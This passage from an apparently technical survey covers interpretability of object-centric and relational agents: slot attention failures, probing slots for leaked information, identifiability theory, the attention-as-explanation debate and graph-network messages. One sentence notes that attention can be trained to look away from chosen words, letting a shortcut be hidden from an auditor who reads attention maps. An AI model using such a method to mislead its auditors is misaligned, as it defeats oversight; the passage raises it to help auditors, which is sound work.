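| Paddle | −2 | −1, 1 | 0.12, 0.88 | 0.07, 0.69 |

The mean for slot 1 is 0.51 × 2 + 0.42 × 1 + 0.07 × (−2) = 1.30, and the mean for slot 2 is −0.99. If the recurrent unit replaced the old values with these means, slot 1's shares in the next round would be 0.99, 0.91 and 0.01. After two rounds, slot 1 represents the ball and slot 2 the paddle, although a little of slot 1's content comes from the paddle.

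This procedure does not define what an object is. The training signal usually comes from reconstructing the image. A decoder turns each slot into its own image and mask, rescales the masks so that they add up to 1 at every pixel, and sums the masked images. Training reduces the squared difference between this sum and the original image. Systems for real photographs, such as DINOSAUR, reconstruct the features of a large pretrained vision network instead of the pixels. The signal can also come from a task. When Locatello and colleagues trained a model only to predict the properties of objects, its attention still separated the objects fairly well.

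The usual measure of success is the adjusted Rand index, which compares the model's grouping of pixels with the true one. A random grouping scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100 percent. Slot attention scored 98.8 percent on rendered scenes with up to six simple solids. Everyday photographs are much harder. *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* (Zhao, Kannala and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on the COCO photo collection, and the best scored 42.7 percent.

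### Objects that come with names

Slots are not labeled, so to find which one represents the ball, an auditor has to look at the slots' masks or match slots to known objects by how much they overlap. This matching sometimes fails completely. *Do-JEPA* (2026) tried to use slots on CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects with questions about what would have happened if a certain object had been different. The overlap between the slots and the objects in the questions never exceeded 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1, so *Do-JEPA* could not apply any intervention that mentioned an object by name.

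A supervised detector avoids this problem because it learns from pictures that people have labeled with boxes and classes. For each object, it outputs a class, a box and usually a confidence score. Segmentation models outline each object's exact shape, though some don't label it. An auditor can read a detector's output directly, but that output covers only the classes the detector was trained on. The detector misses or mislabels objects outside those classes.

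For Atari games, *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) provides two programs that list the objects on the screen with their category, position, size and colour. One finds objects in the picture, using their colours and rules about where they can appear. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the score, but only the paddle appears between the white lines. The other program reads the console's 128 bytes of memory. To learn what each byte stores, the researchers tracked objects during play and looked for bytes that changed with them. They also altered bytes to see what happened on the screen.

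On seven games, the memory reader scored 94 percent on F1, which combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the program reports. SPOC and SPACE, two methods that learn to discover objects, scored 77 and 31 percent. However, Delfosse and colleagues measured the memory reader against their own colour-based program, so its 94 percent mostly shows that two hand-written programs agree. They disagree in Ms. Pac-Man, for example, when a ghost blinks off the screen and the memory reader keeps reporting it. An agent trained on the memory reader's output could therefore react to an object that nobody watching the game can see.

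Named lists also leave things out. OCAtari lists small objects that the agent can interact with and treats mazes and walls as background. An agent that receives only the list may still learn where the walls are if they never move. The policy's weights would then encode the walls' positions, but an auditor reading the list would not see them.

### Wrong divisions

Slot attention can divide a scene wrongly in several ways, and each one interferes with a different step of an audit.

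When a model has more slots than the scene has objects, the spare slots compete with the useful ones, and Zhao and colleagues find that this often breaks objects into parts. If an enemy's head is in one slot and its body in another, an auditor who deletes the first slot may see the agent still dodge and wrongly conclude that the enemy doesn't affect the agent's behavior.

An agent can score well even when its slots divide the scene badly. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) examines a planning agent on PushT, a task in which a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block to a target position. The agent planned well, although its slots broke up the objects and mixed them with the background. It also received the pusher's position as a separate input, and its training included predicting some slots from others. Without those two aids, its success fell. Nazirjonov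 and colleagues suspect that the agent used the position input as a shortcut, which an auditor inspecting only the slots would miss.

Several slots can also settle on the same region of an object. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, measure this with a soft version of intersection over union. If pₙ and qₙ are the shares of patch n that go to two slots, their overlap is

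IoU(p, q) = Σₙ pₙqₙ / Σₙ (pₙ + qₙ − pₙqₙ)

Chatzisavvas and colleagues merge the most overlapping pair of slots, recompute the scores and repeat until no pair exceeds a threshold. In the example with the ball and paddle, the overlap falls from 0.16 in the first round to 0.04 in the second. On PASCAL VOC photographs, merging slots this way raised the average overlap between each true object and its best-matching mask from 44.0 to 47.8 percent.

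An auditor can compute the same overlap score without changing the model, and should do so before deleting a slot, because if two slots represent the same enemy, deleting either one may change nothing. But the score doesn't detect when an object is split cleanly between slots, because slots that cover its left and right halves hardly overlap.

The most severe form of duplication is slot collapse, in which several slots converge on one dominant component while weaker ones get no slot. *When Attention Collapses* (Houba, 2026) studied it in signals that add together, such as overlapping sounds. Every patch of such an input contains some of the loudest source, so giving the slots different patches does not give them different sources. In sound mixtures from the FUSS benchmark, two or more active slots peaked at the same place in 29 percent of cases with several sources. The rate fell to 5 percent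 when the slots worked one after another and each reduced the weight of what earlier slots had accounted for. Ordinary images are less vulnerable because most objects occupy separate regions, but an agent that works from sonar or radio signals could be much more vulnerable.

Locatello and colleagues observed that slot attention usually spreads a uniform background over all the slots. They considered this harmless because the objects stay separate and the image is still reconstructed correctly. It matters more to an auditor, because a change of background could alter every slot and therefore the action. Other models give the background its own slot. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations, in which one slot holds the table, covering 122 of 196 patches, and smaller slots follow the cube and the goal marker.

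Published scores often don't show these differences, because the most common version of the Rand index ignores background pixels. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, DINOSAUR scored 89.4 percent on textured scenes with this foreground version, with a spread of only 0.3. When background pixels were included, it scored 50.7 percent with a spread of 24.1. The trained copies evidently separated the objects from one another in similar ways but treated the background very differently. The foreground version also gives higher scores to groupings that are too coarse. Chatzisavvas and colleagues refuse to report it for that reason, although their merging doubled it on one dataset.

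The way a model divides a scene can change from one training run to the next. On a dataset of simple block shapes, one of the five models that Locatello and colleagues trained cut the image into stripes. They left it out of the average and noted that its high reconstruction error made it easy to spot. More often, the model finds the same objects but assigns them to different slots. An auditor who identifies slot 1 as the pusher in one trained model therefore has to identify the slots again after retraining. If the model draws its starting slots at random, the auditor may have to do this for every new scene.

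### What a slot contains beyond its mask

Locatello and colleagues suggested checking attention masks to see whether a model has specialized in unwanted ways, but said more work was needed on whether the masks explain its predictions. A slot-based model may have two sets of masks. Those from the attention step show where a slot gets its features, and those from the decoder show which pixels it draws. Zhao and colleagues found that the decoder's masks usually outline objects better. But the policy receives the slot's vector, which may contain information that neither set of masks shows.

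The main reason is that the features have usually mixed information from different parts of the image before they reach the slots. Each feature in a convolutional network depends on a neighbourhood that grows with every layer, and every patch in a vision transformer can exchange information with every other patch. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* argues that competition over patches stops any slot from taking in the whole image, so no slot can use whole-scene statistics as a shortcut. This argument holds only if each patch's features describe that patch alone.

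In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network's features for one part of an object describe only that part. They averaged a pretrained network's features over one part, such as a bird's wing, and trained a linear classifier on them to predict properties of another, such as the head. Features from the wrong part predicted these properties almost as well as features from the right part.

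Some of this predictive power could come from real correlation, since birds with a certain beak tend to have certain wings. To separate correlation from leakage, Aniraj and colleagues repeated the test with early masking, in which a network processes each part with the rest of the image hidden. Anything the wing then predicts about the head must come from correlation, and the extra predictive power without early masking is leakage. Early masking reduced leakage substantially. However, the parts they tested all belonged to one object, and separate objects may leak less.

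*GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) reports a similar measurement for an agent. The agent learns a world model, which predicts how its slots will change after an action, and searches for actions that bring the slots close to those of a goal image. For PushT, it has four slots of 128 numbers each. The researchers froze the model and trained two kinds of probe to predict known quantities from a slot's numbers. The linear probes are weighted sums of those numbers, and the nonlinear probes are small neural networks. The researchers tested both on 1,200 frames not used to train the probes. The table shows the correlation between predicted and true values in one training run, with the linear probe first and the nonlinear one second.

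| Slot, by where its mask falls | Pusher position | Block position | Block angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.676, 0.966 | 0.884, 0.986 | 0.397, 0.897 |
| Pusher | 0.999, 0.999 | 0.873, 0.917 | 0.526, 0.669 |
| Part of the block | 0.915, 0.967 | 0.963, 0.984 | 0.677, 0.839 |
| Block | 0.688, 0.708 | 0.999, 0.999 | 0.934, 0.976 |

The slot whose mask covers the pusher predicts the pusher's position almost perfectly. It also predicts the block's position with a correlation of 0.873, or about 76 percent of the variation. Donninelli and Panizon conclude that a slot can focus on one object and still encode information about another.

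Some of this must come from correlation between the objects themselves. The pusher moves the block by touching it, so the two are often close together, and the pusher's position alone is enough for a fair guess at the block's. A probe given only the pusher's true position would show how much of the result this correlation explains, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

The other training runs roughly limit how much the correlation between the pusher's and block's positions can explain. In the first run, the pusher's slot also gave the pusher's position almost perfectly, and a nonlinear probe on that slot predicted the block's position with a correlation of 0.846 (about 72 percent of the variation). That probe could use anything the pusher's position reveals about the block, so the position alone should not allow a correlation much above that. In the run shown in the table, the same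 kind of probe reached 0.917 (about 84 percent). If both probes trained equally well, correlation between the positions could explain most of the result, but at least 12 percentage points come from somewhere else. The extra information can't be the pusher's earlier movement, because the model encodes each image separately. It is most likely leakage from the block's part of the image.

The background slot hardly changes between frames and contributes less than 0.01 percent of the total variance of the four slots, yet a nonlinear probe could recover the positions of both objects from it almost exactly. An auditor who ignored this slot would miss a nearly complete description of the scene. It is unclear whether the agent uses that description. The planner scores a plan by the squared distance between predicted and goal slots, and the background slot changes too little to affect this distance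 much, but the network that predicts the next slots could still use it.

In the third run, a single slot predicted both the pusher's position (0.996) and the block's (0.998), so the slots hardly separated the two objects. This run also had the highest planning success on PushT.

Leaked information matters most if it guides the decision. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026) reports that two slot-based models answered a question about an image correctly while relying on the wrong slot. The paper used gradient attribution to identify which slots the models relied on, and this method has the weaknesses of gradient saliency maps. The example therefore suggests a problem but doesn't show how common it is.

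### Changing one slot at a time

A more direct test is to change one slot and measure what else changes. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) uses an extreme version of this test, removing all slots but one and generating an image from the one that remains. An earlier model, Stable-LSD, rebuilt the image well from the full set of slots, but from a single slot it produced mostly texture that poorly matched the intended object. The paper's explanation is that training on whole scenes allows information about one object to spread over several slots. Some of the failure may also come from the test itself because, as the paper notes, a single slot is unlike any input in training. The same objection applies to half-blurred Atari frames. The paper's own model adds register slots, which don't depend on the image and absorb leftover attention,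 and its single slots produce more faithful objects.

*GDLAM* (2026) makes smaller changes and records their effects more systematically. Its model learns robot actions from video and does not use slot attention. The model's internal numbers are divided into groups that should each describe a different part of the scene. The test alters one group at a time, decodes the result, and measures how much the features in each group's region change relative to their normal size. The results form a response matrix, which has large values only on the diagonal if the groups are separate.

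In a second test, *GDLAM* trains a model to predict each group from the others without altering anything. Two groups can contain the same information even if changing one doesn't affect the other's region, and only the second test would detect this. The GOLeWM probes are closer to the second test, since they show what a slot contains and not the effect of changing it.

*Do-JEPA* changes the action instead of a slot. It compares 5,000 pairs of PushT sequences whose actions differ briefly at the start and records which slot diverges first. A single slot diverged first in 79 percent of pairs, but each of the four slots was first about a quarter of the time, so a slot's fixed number did not indicate which object the action reached first. The paper therefore limits its main claim, about how effects pass from one object to the next, to variables that already match known objects.

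For a policy, the response matrix needs another column that shows how much the action changes when each slot changes. Without it, an auditor could see that a slot's decoded image contains only the pusher but miss that the policy also uses that slot to locate the block.

### When slots are guaranteed to match objects

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, proved that a model can recover the true objects without labels under certain conditions. They treat the image as the output of a function f that takes a few numbers for each object, such as position and size, and produces pixels. Two conditions apply to f. First, each pixel may depend on only one object. Second, no object may consist of two independent parts. If J(S) is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels in S with respect to the object's numbers, then for every split of the object's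 pixels into S₁ and S₂,

rank J(S₁ ∪ S₂) < rank J(S₁) + rank J(S₂)

Describing a whole object takes fewer numbers than describing two of its parts separately. The position of a car's front, for example, largely determines the position of its back.

The model must also preserve all the information in the scene, use no more numbers than the scene requires, and decode each pixel from only one slot. Every slot then corresponds to exactly one object. The proof depends on the model's limited capacity. If one slot encoded pixels from two objects in full, too little capacity would remain for the rest of the scene, and the model would have to spread the information about some pixel over several slots, which the last condition forbids.

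Real models have more capacity than their scenes require. The PushT scene has five changing quantities (two coordinates for the pusher, two for the block, and the block's angle), while GOLeWM has 512 numbers to encode them. GOLeWM also has no image decoder, so it does not meet the last condition. When Brady and colleagues tested three existing models with more numbers than the scenes needed, the slots contained information about several objects. The masks could still be accurate, presumably because the decoder ignored the extra information, but a policy that reads the slots directly could use it.

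Their slot identifiability score is how much a slot reveals about its own object minus the most it reveals about any other object. For the pusher's slot in the GOLeWM table, squaring the nonlinear correlations gives roughly 0.998 − 0.841 = 0.16, where a perfect slot would score 1 if the objects were unrelated. Even a perfect slot scores lower when the objects' positions are correlated, so an auditor would need to know how high such a slot could score in the same scenes.

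Reflections, transparent objects and the borders where one object hides another all break the rule of one object per pixel. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to some of these cases, allowing objects to affect the same pixels as long as the interactions between objects are simpler than those within one object. In the simplest such case, one object can add to a pixel's value but cannot change how the pixel responds to the other object. *LinSlot* (2026) extends recovery to the properties inside a slot, under further assumptions about their distribution, but leaves their order, scale and starting point undetermined. An auditor would then have a number that tracks an object's height, but would still have to find out that it represented height and in what units.

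The 2023 theorem allows objects to be correlated, but it requires that every combination of their properties can occur. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin was always beside the far wall. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a slot model trained only on those levels would separate the two, and the model might represent them as a single object. A model that separates the objects correctly in its training scenes can also fail on new combinations. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) gives conditions under which the separation carries over, and notes that researchers often don't test whether it does. An auditor who moves the coin creates a new combination, and should check that the slots still separate the objects before drawing conclusions from the agent's behavior.

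## What attention weights and graph messages show about relations

The right action often depends on a relation between objects, such as whether a key fits a lock or whether a teammate is close enough to help, and a correct list of objects doesn't show how an agent combines them. Relational architectures compute relations in a separate step, which produces numbers that an auditor can inspect. These are weights for each pair of entities in a network with attention, and messages for each edge in a graph network. Both are easy to draw as arrows between objects. The drawings look like explanations, but whether they are faithful depends on what the rest of the network does with the numbers.

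### Self-attention between entities

Self-attention updates every entity with information from the others. In the version that Zambaldi and colleagues use, three learned linear maps convert the vector of entity i into a query qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The queries and key vectors determine the weights:

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors. Entity i then receives a weighted mix of the values:

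aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

The weights of each receiving entity add up to 1. If wᵢⱼ is large, researchers say that entity i "attends to" entity j.

Agents usually run several copies of this calculation, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned maps. A small network combines the heads' outputs, and the agent adds the result to the entity's old vector, which completes one attention block. With several blocks in a row, the agent can combine relations, for example that one key opens a box and that the box contains another key.

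The result aᵢ depends on the values as well as the weights. Suppose three entities have the values 1, 2 and 3. If all the weight is on the second entity, the result is 2. If the first and third entities get half the weight each, the result is also 2. Diagrams of the weights in these two cases would share no arrows, but the rest of the network receives the same number. An entity whose value is close to zero contributes almost nothing, even if its weight is large.

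### Keys and locks in Box-World

Zambaldi and colleagues designed Box-World, a game that requires an agent to relate objects wherever they are in a room of 12 by 12 pixels. A loose key is a single coloured pixel. A box is two adjacent pixels, with the lock on the right and the contents, usually another key, on the left. The lock's colour shows which key opens it. One box contains a gem, and the agent has to reach it by opening a series of boxes in the right order. Each key works only once, so opening a wrong box makes the level unsolvable.

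The agent's entities are grid cells, not keys and locks. Two convolutional layers compute each cell's features, and the agent adds the cell's x and y coordinates. Both layers use 2 by 2 filters, so each cell's features depend on a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. This patch can contain both a lock and the key beside it, so a cell that an auditor labels "lock" may also encode what is in the box. After the attention blocks, the agent keeps only the highest value of each feature across all cells, and a small network turns these maxima into an action.

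Zambaldi and colleagues examined the attention weights of cells containing objects on the route to the gem. In one head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. In another, each key attended mostly to the agent's own pixel, which may help the agent locate things relative to itself.

A key has the same colour as its lock, so the first pattern could have come from colour matching. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the analysis with coded inputs that paired keys and locks arbitrarily. Keys still attended to the locks they opened, and locks to their keys, so the network had evidently learned the pairings.

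This pattern does not show the agent's choice. A key may fit one lock on the route to the gem and another that leads to a dead end. Zambaldi and colleagues write that the weights "reflect the options available to the agent". An auditor would also want to know which lock the agent will choose and why, which depends on how the later steps combine the options.

The paper's success rates answer a different question. The comparison agent had extra convolutional layers in place of the attention blocks.

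| Test levels | With attention | Without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training, up to 4 boxes in a row | Over 98% solved | Under 75% solved |
| 6, 8 or 10 boxes in a row | Over 88% | 5% for 6 boxes, 0% for 8 and 10 |
| Key-lock pairs never needed to reach the gem in training | 97% | 13% |

All three rows report performance, and the last two report generalization. None of them measures interpretability, since an agent could solve every level with attention weights that nobody can interpret. The results on new pairs indirectly support the researchers' interpretation of the weights. If a head had learned a general rule for which keys open which locks, the agent should handle unfamiliar pairs, and it did. But the pairs had appeared on dead-end branches during training, so they were not entirely new to the agent. Both generalization tests changed the levels, not the weights. A more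 direct test would suppress the weight between a key and its lock and check whether the agent stops going to that lock.

### Do attention weights explain a decision?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from language processing. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models that classify texts or answer questions about them. In these models, a recurrent network reads the words in order and produces a vector for each, attention assigns each word a weight, and the model bases its answer on the weighted sum of the vectors. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights faithfully explained the answer, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different answers.

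Agreement here is measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For IMDB film reviews, the average agreement between attention weights and gradients was 0.37, and agreement between attention weights and the effect of deleting a word was about 0.3. In distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts, agreement with gradients was only about 0.1.

Next they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text. The prediction often hardly moved, even where one word had originally received most of the weight. Finally, they searched for the most different set of weights that kept the prediction within 0.01 of the original. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

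JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(β ‖ m), where m = (α + β)/2

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. JSD ranges from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. For many texts, the search found weights close to this maximum. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", while the alternative weights highlighted "was". The model's prediction was 0.01 (strongly negative) in both cases.

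The exceptions included detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where altering the attention weights did change the predictions for patients with the disease. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are such reliable signs of diabetes that the model's predictions depend on them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted those weights by hand, separately for each text, and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. An average IMDB review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights are bound to give the same result. The existence of these alternatives does not make the model's own weights meaningless. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as one possible explanation of the output among several.

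They proposed several tests. In the simplest, they gave every word the same weight and retrained the model. On two news datasets, the F1 score hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934), so learned attention weights could explain little of the model's performance there. They also retrained the original model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied considerably between runs, so some of the differences that Jain and Wallace found would have arisen from retraining alone.

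They then trained complete models to copy the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible. This partly worked. On IMDB, one such model scored 0.906 and the original scored 0.902, and the average JSD between their attention weights was 0.405. The trained models' weights could not differ from the original weights as much as the hand-inserted weights did without changing the predictions more.

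In the most informative test, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. The table gives that model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
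| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model more than weights it learned for itself, and the deliberately different weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. Ordinary attention weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. But the test doesn't establish which words the model being audited depends on, which is what an auditor needs to know. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the alternative models are a reason for caution for anyone who wants attention to provide a single faithful explanation.

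Very different attention weights could probably also lead a policy to the same action, since the Box-World agent combines a hundred or more cells to choose between four moves. Attention weights can also be deliberately misleading. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) cites work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to keep their accuracy while directing attention away from selected words. A developer could use the same method to hide a shortcut from an auditor who only looks at attention maps.

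### Why mixed entities make attention misleading

Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed much better with gradients when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately. On IMDB, the average agreement rose from 0.37 to 0.65. They suggest that a recurrent network lowers agreement because it mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector. A heat map then shows a large weight on "was", but the vector there may contain information from "waste".

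Tutek and Šnajder tried to fix this during training. One of their methods adds a penalty that keeps each word's vector after the recurrent network, hₜ, close to the vector that went in, eₜ:

penalty = (δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

T is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. They conclude that such training makes attention weights more credible as explanations. They also argue that it is a good sign if altering the weights changes the predictions, because fewer alternative explanations then fit the same prediction.

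This is an argument for dividing the scene into objects before relating them. If a slot describes only one object, as a word vector without context describes only one word, attending to that slot can only bring in information about that object. The advantage disappears if slots also encode information about other objects, as in GOLeWM, where the pusher's slot also encoded the block's position.

Even with perfect slots, it is fully available only in the first attention block. Every entity then receives a mixture of the others, and an arrow that starts at a key in the second block may carry information about a lock or the agent. Attention rollout tries to correct for this by multiplying the weights of successive blocks:

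R = Πₗ (A⁽ˡ⁾ + I) / 2

A⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of attention weights in block l, and the identity matrix I represents the part of each vector that passes through unchanged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists two standard methods for transformers, which are networks built mainly from attention blocks. One is rollout, and the other extends layer-wise relevance propagation to attention. Rollout follows the weights through the network but ignores the values, so it would still give two different explanations for the same result in the example with values 1, 2 and 3.

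### From looking at weights to changing them

The dispute remains open. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), no theoretical result settles it, since both sides had relied mainly on experiments. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal case against attention is mistaken. They isolate the part of the attention weights that affects the output, which they call efficient attention, and report that it provides minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for the prediction in language tasks that depend on context. If that holds for policies, auditors would have to compute efficient attention rather than only plot the raw weights.

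Individual heads can follow patterns that people recognize. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) cites heads in the language model BERT that attend to a word at a fixed distance or in a particular grammatical relation. The head that matches keys to locks is similar. A recognizable pattern suggests a good hypothesis about what the head does, but the rest of the network may not use the head's output.

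*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that researchers should test attention heads by altering or removing them. It cites experiments by Serrano and Smith in which removing highly weighted words often had little effect, while removing low-weight words sometimes caused complete failure.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether four small language models would use distant context better if they attended more to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which seemed to help models retain context. They added a constant to the attention score of each such token before the softmax. This raised the attention these tokens received by 16 and 24 percent in the two models for which they give figures. Two of the four models behaved as before, one showed tentative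 signs of getting worse, and one had mixed effects that roughly cancelled out. However, adding commas at clause boundaries did improve predictions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through the content of their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive.

They verified the increase in attention only for words five positions away, but looked for changes in behaviour at distances of 40 to 90. The increase was also small in absolute terms, from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in one model, so a stronger intervention might have had an effect. Still, the experiment shows that even a reliable relationship between attention and behaviour is not enough to predict what happens when someone changes the attention.

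### Attention over slots in a game-playing agent

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents STICA, an agent that combines attention with slots. STICA encodes each image as five slots and a separate representation of the static background, and it learns its policy from a world model's predictions. The policy is a transformer that takes the slots and an extra action token, whose final vector determines the action. A second transformer of the same kind estimates the value of the situation.

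STICA also restricts which slots can influence the action. A small network gives each slot k a score pₖ between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the object matters for the decision. The policy multiplies the ordinary attention weights by factors computed from the scores and rescales them to add up to 1. For the action token, this gives

weight of slot k = wₖpₖ / (w₀ + Σₗ wₗpₗ)

where w₀ is the token's weight on itself. Between slots i and j, the factor is

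pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

so slots with similar scores near 0 or 1 exchange information freely and slots with opposite scores hardly do.

These scores may be more useful to an auditor than ordinary attention weights. If a slot's score is exactly 0, it has no direct influence on the action token. If all the other scores are exactly 0 or 1, it has no indirect influence either, because it can only pass information to other slots that the action token ignores. A low nonzero score does not rule out influence. If an obstacle has a score of 0.1 and the goal has a score of 0.9, the factor between them is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so some information about the obstacle can enter the goal's slot and reach the action from there.

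Nishimoto and Matsubara tested the agent on Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks in which a simulated robot has to reach a green area or press a green button among obstacles. They averaged the attention from each slot to the action or value token and overlaid the averages on the slots' masks. For the value network, the resulting maps highlighted only the current target. The policy attended mostly to the target and somewhat to other objects. When they retrained the agent without the scores, its attention spread over many objects, and without the separate background representation it spread over the background as well. The complete agent averaged 12.38 over eight tasks, compared with 10.20 for DreamerV3, a strong agent without object slots.

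Nishimoto and Matsubara did not check any of the attention maps by intervention. Comparing an agent with a retrained variant shows that a component changes the maps, but it does not show that either agent's action depends on the highlighted objects. They state that they use "causality" to mean dependence between the network's inputs, not causality as defined in causal inference. Their maps also average over the attention layers, so they would hide a single head that tracks an obstacle.

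The value network's maps suggest that it ignores obstacles. If it does, the agent may have no estimate of how dangerous a route is. This is especially worth testing because Nishimoto and Matsubara scored their agents on reward alone, although Safety Gym also provides costs for unsafe behaviour. An auditor could move only an obstacle into the robot's path and record whether the estimated value and the action change.

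### What a graph network computes

Attention sends the same value from an entity to all the others and changes only its weight. A graph network can compute a different message for every pair. It also allows each edge k to have its own attributes eₖ, such as whether two players are on the same team, and the whole graph to have attributes u, such as the score of the match. If edge k runs from node s to node r, one round of computation is

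e′ₖ = φᵉ(eₖ, v_r, v_s, u)

ē′ᵢ = Σ e′ₖ, over all edges k that end at node i

v′ᵢ = φᵛ(ē′ᵢ, vᵢ, u)

u′ = φᵘ(ē′, v̄′, u)

As in the planets example, φᵉ computes the messages and φᵛ updates each node from their sum. A third function, φᵘ, updates the attributes of the whole graph from the combined messages ē′ and the combined nodes v̄′. All three functions are learned networks. Messages are usually summed, but they can be combined in other ways.

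An auditor can therefore examine what one particular object contributes to another. This contribution is a vector of unlabeled numbers, so researchers have looked for ways to make it readable, such as measuring the vector's length or finding a formula for it.

### Predicting flat agents from outside

*Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning* (Tacchetti, Song and colleagues, 2018) used the length of messages to study how agents influence one another. One of its games, Stag Hunt, has two or four agents, 3 stags and 12 apples. An agent can collect an apple alone for a reward of 5. A stag is worth 10, but two agents must step on it together to catch it.

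The agents that played the game had no relational structure. Each processed an image with a convolutional layer and a recurrent network. Tacchetti and colleagues recorded 500,000 episodes of trained agents in each game and trained a separate graph network to predict the agents' next actions. This forward model received a list of all the agents, stags and apples with their positions, and whether each stag or apple was available. Its edges started without attributes, so any difference between the messages came from what the model had learned.

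The length of the message from a stag or apple to an agent predicted which of them the agent would move towards or away from in the next step. A stag's message grew much longer when the stag became available and shrank when the agents caught it. Messages between teammates were longer just before they caught a stag than just afterwards. There was no such difference for apples, which need no cooperation. Teammates' messages were also longer when apples were scarce (the correlation between message length and the number of apples was −0.39), presumably because the agents were competing for them.

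Structure can thus serve as an audit tool without being part of the agent. Tacchetti and colleagues needed no access to the agents' internals, and they note that their method could also analyse people or animals. The method could also avoid reducing the agent's performance, because it leaves the agent unchanged. But the auditor needs a list of the objects in every scene and a large record of behaviour.

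However, the messages belong to the forward model, not the agent, and a forward model can accurately predict the agent's actions from information the agent doesn't use. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin was always beside the far wall, so a forward model could perfectly predict the actions of an agent that runs right from the coin's position. The coin would then send a long message, although the agent mostly ignores the coin.

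Like an attention weight, the length of a message is an uncertain measure, because the function φᵛ can shrink a long message or amplify a short one. The equations therefore don't guarantee that longer messages matter more, although Tacchetti and colleagues observed that link in their games. The length also doesn't distinguish an object the agent approaches from one it avoids, and a saliency score has the same limitation.

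To tell help from harm, the researchers trained a second model to predict each agent's total reward for the rest of the episode, and compared its predictions with and without the edge between two teammates:

effect of teammate = R(full graph) − R(graph without the edge)

The difference was positive around the capture of a stag, which means the model predicted a better outcome with information about the teammate's position and behaviour than without it. Half of the training graphs lacked this edge, so a graph without it was not an unfamiliar input, unlike a half-blurred frame shown to a game-playing agent. The comparison shows how the prediction changes when the model has no information about what the teammate is doing, not what would happen if the teammate were gone.

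Tacchetti and colleagues also built forward models into new agents, which learned faster. In Stag Hunt, these agents scored above 25 after about 600,000 steps, compared with a million for ordinary agents. The forward model drew its predictions of the other agents' moves as extra image layers, which a flat policy took as input along with the game image. An auditor could read the agent's predictions of its teammates' moves, but not how the policy responds to them.

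### Messages that turn into formulas

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) recovered an equation for the rule a graph network had learned. They simulated four or eight particles that attract or repel each other and trained the network to predict each particle's acceleration. The network received the particles' positions, velocities, masses and charges, but not the forces.

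Each message normally had 100 numbers. In one version, Cranmer and colleagues limited it to as many numbers as the space had dimensions. In another, they kept all 100 but added a sparsity penalty to the training loss:

loss = mean error in acceleration + 0.01 × mean over edges of Σ |e′ₖ|

where the sum runs over the numbers in the message. (The full loss also includes a very small penalty on the network's weights.) The penalty makes every nonzero number costly, so the network keeps only those it needs. The researchers then took the two or three message components that varied most and tested how well a weighted sum of the true force components could reproduce them. The table gives R², the share of the variation that this sum explains, for simulations in two dimensions.

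| Force | No constraint | Two numbers per message | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
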